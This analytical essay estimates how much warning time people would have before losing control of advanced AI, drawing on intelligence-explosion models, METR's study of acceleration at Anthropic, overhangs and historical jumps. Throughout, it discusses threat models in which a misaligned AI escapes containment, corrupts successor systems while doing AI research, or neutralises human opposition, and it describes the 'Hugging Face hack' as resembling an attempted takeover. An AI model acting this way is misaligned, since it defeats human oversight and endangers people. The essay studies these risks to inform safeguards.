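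Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced their need for such text by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This method suits AI research because a system can often make a change and measure the result quickly, whereas testing an idea in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment.

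Human work is another limit. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest has to wait for them, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Davidson and three economists showed in a 2026 mathematical model that an explosion could still happen if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues say there is no evidence yet on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research down.

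### The time each round takes

Some steps in AI research take time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much time either method could save.

Ord argues that this delay has a larger effect than most models allow. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. In the standard equation with r above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and the curve becomes vertical on a particular date. With the averages from Ho and Whitfill, that date comes about 19 months after the start. Nobody expects infinite capability, and Ord treats the date as a sign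 that the equation must stop being accurate before then.

He shows that growth cannot become vertical unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least three months, at most eight rounds fit in two years, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical, such as dA/dt = A log A, in which the doubling times eventually shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so there is always time for another doubling.

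These results weaken the case for the most extreme takeoffs but do little to guarantee a long warning interval. If each three-month round makes systems eight times as capable, seven doublings take three rounds, or nine months. Larger steps also leave fewer systems of intermediate strength for people to learn from, a danger Ord lists.

A related objection is that experiments in the physical world limit how fast even a very intelligent system can learn. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but they couldn't run each test any faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took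 100.

The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, so it leaves out systems that invent quicker tests. Luuk also accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. His objection therefore applies less to how quickly developers could build a highly capable system than to what the system could do afterwards, such as develop new weapons. The limit could lengthen the interval if a catastrophe requires new physical technology, but it adds little time if the system can do enough damage with computers and existing machines.

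### Why the loop was not yet self-sustaining

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. A developer might double its pace with AI assistants and still need more chips and staff each year to sustain it. In a July 2026 paper on the economics of using AI to speed up AI research, Tom Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues report that Cunningham's team concluded productivity gains had not reached the level required for this, though the gains from newer systems were probably getting close.

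While people still do part of the work, doubling software quality less than doubles total research effort. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the added effort makes up for the problems getting harder. By a rough estimate from the growth equation, each doubling of software quality has to raise effective research effort by at least 44% if r is 1.9, and by at least 78% if r is 1.2. Below that level, progress slows unless the company buys more chips or hires more people.

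This makes the start of an explosion hard to recognise. Just below the threshold, a company that keeps buying chips could still see rapid, accelerating progress. Its results would look much the same just above the threshold, but waiting would have different consequences because limiting its supply of new chips would no longer stop the acceleration.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic provided test results for unreleased models, data on algorithms and training compute, staff surveys, and figures on how much it spent running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information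 it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

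Several of the people involved had not expected this result. thezvi's blog post on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The researchers are therefore less likely to have simply found what they were looking for, but the problems with the measurement remain.

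METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, it estimated, with much uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and that fully autonomous research played a smaller part, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

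Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and faster individual work speeds up the whole company only if nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, limits the company's progress.

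According to an internal figure, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that, if the new code was as useful per line as the old, AI coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output might not double the pace of progress, because the company would also need enough computing power to test the extra ideas.

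### What the study leaves uncertain

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. These are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do, so progress on them may overstate progress in general. The earlier pace at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes underestimated how quickly the models' effects on the world were growing.

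The main evidence for a slower pace is Naam's finding that dependable performance on OpenAI's research tasks grew slowly. This doesn't contradict METR's result, since the two studies examined different companies and METR's provides little evidence about dependability. But if research depends on long chains of work in which one mistake ruins the result, Naam's figures are better evidence of how soon AI could do research without people.

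Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too. That is a real danger, but the redactions mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

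The redactions matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of serious limits from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its conclusion. The study also does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the acceleration might still depend on Anthropic's compute continuing to grow at its usual rate.

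### How early the acceleration was visible

Anthropic's own reports did not make the acceleration clear at first. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. It judged that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, and partly because the company's staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

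METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August edition of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR also found that, overall, the public version of the report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

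METR published this review almost four months after 15 July. If the models had crossed the threshold by that date, people outside the company lost those months before they had begun to agree on what to do. At a four-month doubling time, capability would roughly double during that delay. Such a delay is easier to tolerate when progress is steady, because if the doublings are getting shorter, capability would more than double in the same four months.

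### Forecasts of full automation

Davidson's 2023 forecasts are a useful baseline because his model included the feedback loop of AI doing AI research. He thought it more likely than not that AI would take over three years to go from doing 20% of the tasks in AI research and development to doing all of them.

Some newer extrapolations are much faster. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI leads, which was 26% in August 2026. In his projection, which thezvi quotes, AI leads the company's research by mid-2027, and automation is plausibly nearly complete by the end of that year, about 16 months after the 26% figure. thezvi also says the speedup METR measured is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research becomes increasingly automated.

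Todd's projection is a weak guide to the last part of the process. Companies are likely to automate the easiest work first, so the share could rise quickly to 80% or 90% and then stall on tasks that need judgment. Anthropic's measure also differs from Davidson's, which counts tasks that AI could readily automate rather than those it already leads. Chan and colleagues use different data and arrive at a later date. They project that AI will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. They call this extrapolation tentative, and it assumes that time horizons keep doubling about every three months.

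### Effects on the warning interval

How these views affect the warning interval depends on how software quality relates to dangerous capability, which nobody has measured. As a simple illustration, suppose that dangerous capability doubles whenever software quality does, that seven doublings separate the first warning from loss of control, and that the first doubling would take four months at the old pace. Suppose also that any feedback loop is fully automated from the start.

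| Assumption | Time per doubling | Warning interval |
|---|---|---|
| Problems get harder faster than AI research grows (λ − β = −0.2) | 15% longer each time | 44 months |
| Steady progress | Four months | 28 months |
| The pace doubles once and then stays the same | Two months | 14 months |
| Half the average values of λ and β | 13% shorter each time | 19 months |
| Average values of λ and β | 24% shorter each time | 14 months |

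A single doubling of the pace shortens this interval about as much as an intelligence explosion with the average estimates does. So a 24-month response could arrive too late even if Ord is right about the limits on extreme growth and the loop never sustains itself. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is close to a doubling. However, the four-month figure may already include some of that acceleration, in which case halving it would count the same effect twice. At METR's low figure of 1.3, the interval would be about 21.5 months, still slightly shorter than the response.

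The two cases differ more when the containment threshold is higher. If 14 doublings separated the warning from loss of control and the pace doubled only once, the interval would be 28 months, which is enough time for the response. With the average estimates of λ and β, it would be only 16 to 17 months, because the later doublings take so little time. Safeguards that raise the containment threshold therefore help much more if the loop is weak.

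An accelerating loop would also lead people to overestimate how much time remained. With the average estimates, the first two doublings take about seven months. If someone then assumed that each of the remaining five would take as long as the second, they would expect another 15 months, when there would be little more than seven.

The point of no return could also come earlier than a test of the system's ability to escape would suggest. Ord warns, as do Chan and colleagues, that a misaligned system working on AI research could corrupt the systems that come after it. It might do this before it could escape itself, and people might not notice until a later system was strong enough to escape. As people do less of the research, they could also lose the expertise needed to find the fault.

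AI could also shorten the response. It might find and fix software faults as quickly as other systems learn to exploit them, but it has less effect on work such as making and distributing a vaccine. If 10 of the 24 months in the example go to technical work and 14 to agreement and adoption, AI that doubles the speed of the technical work reduces the response to 19 months, which is still five months longer than a 14-month interval.

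## Sudden jumps from unused hardware and software

A feedback loop in AI research would shorten the warning interval over several rounds of improvement. The interval could also shrink all at once if a developer started using an *overhang*, meaning available but unused hardware or software that a new method or decision could put to use immediately.

### Hardware overhang

In a *hardware overhang*, the chips needed to use a capability on a large scale exist before anyone knows how to produce it. If only an algorithm is missing, the capability can be used widely once someone discovers that algorithm, without waiting for more chips.

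ChatGPT's success in 2022 depended on an overhang of this kind. The Second Thoughts newsletter article *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. These chips also suited language models, and factories could easily switch to new designs. Huge amounts of text were already digital. The world's supply of computing power for AI has since grown about a thousandfold.

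Little of that spare capacity is left. By May 2026, demand was high enough to keep even four-year-old AI chips busy, and their rental prices were rising. But a developer with no idle chips can still reassign chips from its customers to a new system. It would lose revenue, which it might accept if it had just found a decisive algorithm. A system that had escaped its developer would have a harder time finding unused chips.

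Without an overhang, growth has to wait for construction. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. Robot production would also lag, even if robots' abilities improved overnight, as Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up*. A hardware overhang therefore adds most to the dangers an AI system can pose through computers alone.

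### How many copies existing chips could run

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives rough figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained on about 10,000 graphics chips and could run on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies at once, each handling many conversations. The ratio grows with model size, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run.

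Estimating how much work the copies could do takes more assumptions. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that

- a training run uses 10²⁷ calculations over 100 days, or 10²⁵ a day
- the same chips are a third as efficient when they run the finished model
- each token takes 3 × 10¹¹ calculations
- a day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens.

The chips then produce about 1.1 × 10¹³ tokens a day, which is the work of about 22 million researchers.

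Chan and colleagues reach a similar figure from a developer's total capacity. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. They divide this by 500,000 tokens per researcher per day, a figure from a test in which AI agents worked on research tasks for up to eight hours, and get the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and in the paper's main text they cautiously write "at least millions of top human researchers".

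Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converts this into a number of digital workers in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. The other uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour a person would need. Combining the two gives an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The report also gives the result of an older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses.

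| Method | Main assumption | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Training run in the example | 500,000 tokens per day of work | 22 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 500,000 tokens per day of work | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from human thought | 240,000 tokens per day of work | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens per day of work | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | 10¹⁵ calculations per second | 100,000 |

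These figures count human workdays, and the number of instances would be smaller. For example, one instance running continuously at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, or nearly nine workdays at 500,000 tokens each. OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens would then come from about 2.3 million instances.

The weakest assumption is that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. If the first such system needed 100 times as much computing power for each day of work, Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers would become 200,000, still far more than the thousands that leading AI companies employ. If it needed 10,000 times as much, there would be only 2,000, and the overhang would be small at first, though it could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year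 since 2023. At that rate, a 10,000-fold reduction would take about three and a half years.

### Software overhang

A *software overhang* exists when known methods or tools could add a capability to an existing model, but nobody has applied them yet. A developer could add the capability without retraining the model, for example by giving it a web browser, letting it reason for longer, or putting it in a better *harness*, a program that splits a project into smaller tasks and passes them to the model.

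The test ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can matter. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view.

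The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but it is a poor way to find out what the model could do with better tools. A safety test has the same weakness if the testers use a weaker harness than later users will have. Even a test with the best harness available can't show what the model could do with a better one invented a month later.

### Whether a pause creates an overhang

Some people object to pausing AI development because they expect it to create an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* sets out the argument. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Capabilities then rise very quickly until they return to the old trend, and safety researchers get little time with the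 intermediate models.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated the jump after a three-year pause on the largest training runs. Three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would make a run of the same cost 64 times as large. Better algorithms might multiply that by another 64, and higher spending by eight, for a total factor of about 32,000.

The factor for chips is probably much too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that the price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so it would cost only about a third as much after three years. The total would then be about 1,500, mostly from algorithms and spending, which a pause might also slow.

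The essay argues that a pause would reduce every input to AI progress. Companies would order fewer chips, chip makers would invest less in better ones, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the remaining work also has to happen in sequence. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a developer would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ calculations if it had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

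Several commenters replied that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs, so companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms on smaller ones. This is a strong objection to relying on a narrow pause, but also a reason for a pause to cover chips. One commenter preferred to delay chip factories, because a five-year delay in opening a large factory is much harder to make up than lost time in software.

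The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests a limit on training runs that rises gradually. A government could plan a gradual increase, but a court might strike down the limit, or politicians might drop it after a rival country's breakthrough. AI Impacts thinks complete reversals are unusual. In 1974, for example, American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and a year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines.

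AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a pause had led to sudden catch-up growth. The closest case was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

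A commenter on the AI Impacts article objects that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. This makes the historical search less reassuring. But a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips more than the pause in car speed record attempts slowed progress in jet engines, because AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, while fast cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines. The evidence favours a partial catch-up after a pause over a full one.

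### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. If a quantity had been growing by two a year, was 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

The researchers studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. They found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 trends and of at least 100 years' in 15. Many of the older records were too patchy to show a clear trend, so the researchers also judged which jumps were unmistakable. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, caused unmistakable jumps of more than a century in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the share for technology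 in general is probably lower.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. In image recognition, a system called AlexNet made a well-known advance in 2012, but the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as an example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could already fly about as fast as a record-breaking ocean liner of 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft improved until one crossed the ocean in 1919, about four times as fast as any ship. The first intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump, and Grace thinks anyone following rocket progress could plausibly have predicted it.

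A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. In 15 of the trends, the growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect the next steps to take less time too.

World output has jumped less often. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the logic of Christiano's test to historical estimates. Besides the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, it found only one other probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when farming began. But a single technology can jump while total output grows smoothly.

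### Whether AI abilities emerge suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argued in response that the scoring method often creates this pattern.

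Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores about 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked much less sudden.

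Forecasters can look for gradual improvement in the underlying skills even when a test score stays flat. But the harm may also be all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps does little damage if one of them fails, so the danger could appear suddenly even though each skill improved smoothly. To anticipate it, researchers would have to know in advance which skills to measure.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose quickly in 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The July score shows that the rise took more than one step, but anyone who waited for a clearly non-zero score had less than two months to prepare for a system that could solve most of the puzzles.

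### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd reads the improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as about six months of progress, but outside estimates on Epoch AI's version put the model in line with the existing trend.

Todd suggests that Anthropic's version may give more weight to programming and other long tasks. However, a reader pointed out that the outside estimate only converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so both results come from the same measurements. The two results can both be right if Anthropic had been behind its competitors, as Todd says it was, because a model that caught up with them would be a jump for the company but not for AI as a whole.

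Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are that the result was a fluke or a case of catching up, or that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate. He doubts that AI assistance was responsible, because Greenblatt estimated that it made researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up progress by about 20%.

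METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. This makes a fluke less likely, and it fits a faster trend better than a single leap.

Making six months of progress in two would put progress four months ahead of the old trend, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But a jump of this size after the warning could still determine whether a response arrives in time. In the worked example with a four-month doubling time, it would use up the four months that people had to spare.

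### How overhangs change the warning interval

At a four-month doubling time, the seven doublings between the detection and containment thresholds take 28 months of ordinary progress. A jump of three doublings between the thresholds shortens the interval to 16 months. A jump of seven could remove it and would still be much too small to appear in AI Impacts' study, so the rarity of hundred-year jumps is little reason to expect a long interval.

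The jump's starting point also matters. Suppose a new algorithm raises capability by nine doublings, starting two doublings below the detection threshold. The first system capable enough to show its misalignment has then already reached the containment threshold, so the interval is zero.

A pause that began before the first warning could lead to the same result. If capability would otherwise have doubled every four months, a three-year pause would delay nine doublings, and a full catch-up would make all nine happen at once. People would have had three years to prepare, but without the evidence that a warning provides. If governments instead limited growth after the pause to one doubling every two months, seven doublings would take 14 months.

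A pause that begins at the first warning is less risky. If it lasts 24 months and progress then resumes at the old rate, the interval grows from 28 months to 52. If the overhang instead allows a full catch-up, six doublings happen as soon as the pause ends and the seventh takes four months, so the interval is 28 months, the same as with no pause. But people then have only four months to study systems stronger than the one that gave the warning, which is a serious loss if their safety methods depend on such systems.

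A software overhang can shorten the interval without a new model. Suppose tests place a model three doublings below the containment threshold, which seems to leave 12 months at four months per doubling. A better harness that adds two doublings cuts this to four months, and one that adds three cuts it to zero. Developers can allow for this by testing with the best available tools and treating the containment threshold as a few doublings lower than they estimate.

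A hardware overhang has its largest effect when the danger depends on the number of copies of an AI system. Suppose a thousand copies are harmless but two million could overwhelm people's defences, and each copy always needs the same amount of computing power. If the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of AI chips, which Second Thoughts says doubles every seven months, reaching two million takes 11 doublings, or more than six years. If the chips already exist, it takes only as long as copying the software and starting it.

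Even then, a developer could get up to about three months' notice during a typical large training run by testing partly trained versions of the new model. If the missing algorithm works on an existing model, the developer would not get this notice either.

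## Whether gradual progress guarantees a usable warning

AI has mostly improved in small steps so far, and sudden jumps would be less of a worry if that continued. Gradual progress is the main reason to expect a warning, but it does not guarantee a usable one.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

- AI passes through intermediate levels of capability on its way to dangerous ones.
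- People use the weaker systems widely.
- Some of these systems fail in the same way as stronger ones would.
- People learn enough from the failures to prevent worse ones.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defends the first two. He argues that an inferior version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that an inferior AGI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expects someone to build the inferior version first, and expects it to change the world before the better one arrives. He thinks this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He pictured AGI arriving in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive advantage.

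For a changed world to serve as a warning, the third and fourth premises must also hold. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports an October 2026 interview in which Christiano supported the third premise. He described the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents as very small-scale harms, and said that the same kind of failure in very powerful systems might be irreversible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's hope that researchers could study systems resembling the dangerous ones also depends on the third premise, and on people using what the researchers learn.

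A guarantee would require all four premises to be certain. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true.

### Whether weaker systems come first and matter

Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are close relatives, but groups of humans can radically outcompete groups of chimpanzees. If the last systems before AGI were like chimpanzees, they would not be very useful, so few people would use them and AGI would come as a shock.

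He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, even if that ability would eventually have helped them. Developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so an AI one stage below AGI would be much more useful than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

He answers other objections the same way. Some people expect AGI to improve itself rapidly, but an inferior AGI would also improve itself, only more slowly. Others expect AGI to be much faster to put into use than ordinary AI, but an inferior AGI should fall in between.

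Systems well short of AGI now write most of Anthropic's code, which supports his claim about usefulness. But his reply about self-improvement shows only that there would be an intermediate stage, not how long it would last. If each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, the most informative systems could be surpassed within a few weeks.

### How gradual improvement can lead to sudden success

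Even a long intermediate stage may show little sign of danger if a plan causes harm only when every step succeeds, as with the ten-step cyberattack in the previous section. If a system succeeds at each step of a 20-step plan with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the plan with probability p²⁰.

| Success at each step | Completes the plan | Fails after at least ten successful steps |
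|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 23% |
| 95% | 36% | 24% |
| 99% | 82% | 8.6% |

Reliability at each step rises by less than a quarter between the first row and the last, but the plan succeeds about 70 times as often. The error rate per step has to fall from 20% to 1%, which is a little over four halvings, or about 17 months if it halves every four months. People who become concerned only when half of all attempts succeed would have about seven months before the success rate reached 82%.

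Counting near misses gives people much more evidence early on. As the last column shows, near misses are about eight times as common as completed plans at 80% reliability. But they become rarer at the end because the system has stopped failing, so someone who tracked only near misses would think the danger was receding just as it became most serious.

A small additional skill can also make a large difference. Suppose the system learns to notice a failed step and can retry it once. Its reliability then rises from 80% to 96% per step, and its chance of completing the plan from 1.2% to 44%. This assumes that the first failure does no lasting damage and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Many real mistakes are harder to undo, especially if they alert someone.

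One test of paid work shows a similarly steep rise. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports figures Christiano gave from a test by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The test uses tasks of about ten hours that clients had given to freelancers. AI systems completed about 40% of them acceptably by November 2026, up from under 2% a year earlier. If each task had 20 independent steps, which is a simplification, a rise in reliability per step from about 82% to 96% would be enough to produce that change.

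### Why economic growth may come too late as a sign

Christiano expected weaker systems to transform the economy first. If they do, growth figures could provide a warning that everyone can see. Kokotajlo doubts this, partly because growth lags behind capability and partly because faster growth and the point of no return might depend on different capabilities. He therefore thinks anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why.

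He describes two scenarios in which economic growth is misleading. In the first, a misaligned AI neutralises its opposition before companies have turned the latest technology into widely used products. People are already alarmed by then, because weaker systems have been very profitable and have caused plenty of smaller incidents. But growth stays at about 3% a year until after the point of no return, then jumps to 300% without a period at 30% in between.

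In the second scenario, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Economic growth then speeds up only gradually, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though the system appeared suddenly. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by whether there are early incidents, how aware people are of the risk, and how many different systems and developers there are.

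New technology can reduce output at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required costly reorganisation before they raised productivity. People watching only the growth figures then might conclude that the technology was disappointing.

Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each version in the months or years before a much better one arrived. His argument is more plausible for software than for products that need a new factory.

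An AI product can spread quickly while barely showing up in growth figures. Purchases made by AI agents on people's behalf grew 80-fold in three months in 2026, according to thezvi, doubling about every two weeks. They started from such a tiny base that they had not yet affected the overall economy. If they had been a millionth of world output at the start, they would still have been less than a ten-thousandth at the end.

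For the same reason, a takeoff can count as fast by Christiano's test even if AI's output grows steadily, as in the earlier example where it quadruples every year. If people's output stays roughly constant, the takeoff tends to count as fast when AI's output grows by more than a factor of about three each year, and as slow when it grows by less. At threefold growth, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do, and total output has roughly doubled over the four years before that.

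Christiano accepted much of this. His estimate of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, rose from 30% when he wrote "Takeoff speeds" to 40–50%, although most of that probability was on cases that only narrowly met that definition. He still expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would make growth visible earlier. Someone who expects AI to replace people entirely in most jobs has less reason to expect these early signs of growth.

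### Failures that people misread or fix superficially

The fourth premise can fail because people disagree about what an incident means. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. In their view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic could accept this description and reply that those missing features are exactly what would have made the incident dangerous.

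thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people do not believe such an incident could grow into a takeover. He thinks it could, but lists several ways it might not. The system might get the test score it wanted and then lose interest in controlling the computers, for example, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it. An incident that stopped early would not settle which of these views was right.

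Even people who agree that a failure is serious may fix only the faults they can see. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) proposes a scale from −2 to 7 for how well companies manage risk. At level 2, a company eventually corrects the specific faults it finds in its earlier models. At level 3, it also pauses development of future models until it has confirmed that the corrections usually work. At level 4, it looks for the flaws in its assumptions, data or procedures that led to the faults.

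The essay's author, a lawyer who spent five years suing makers of dangerous products, knows of no AI company that is reliably at level 4. The ratings are one outsider's judgments, but the scale makes the fourth premise more precise. Level 2 may be enough if each new model fails in the same way as the last, but not if the same underlying cause leads to a different and more harmful failure in the next model.

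Other industries have done better. When Paul O'Neill ran the aluminium company Alcoa, he demanded a root-cause analysis of every accident. The US Navy's submarine programme has never had a reactor accident, but only part of that record comes from learning from failure. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, attributed the record to designing for the worst credible conditions, which meant his engineers did not have to wait for an accident to learn what could go wrong.

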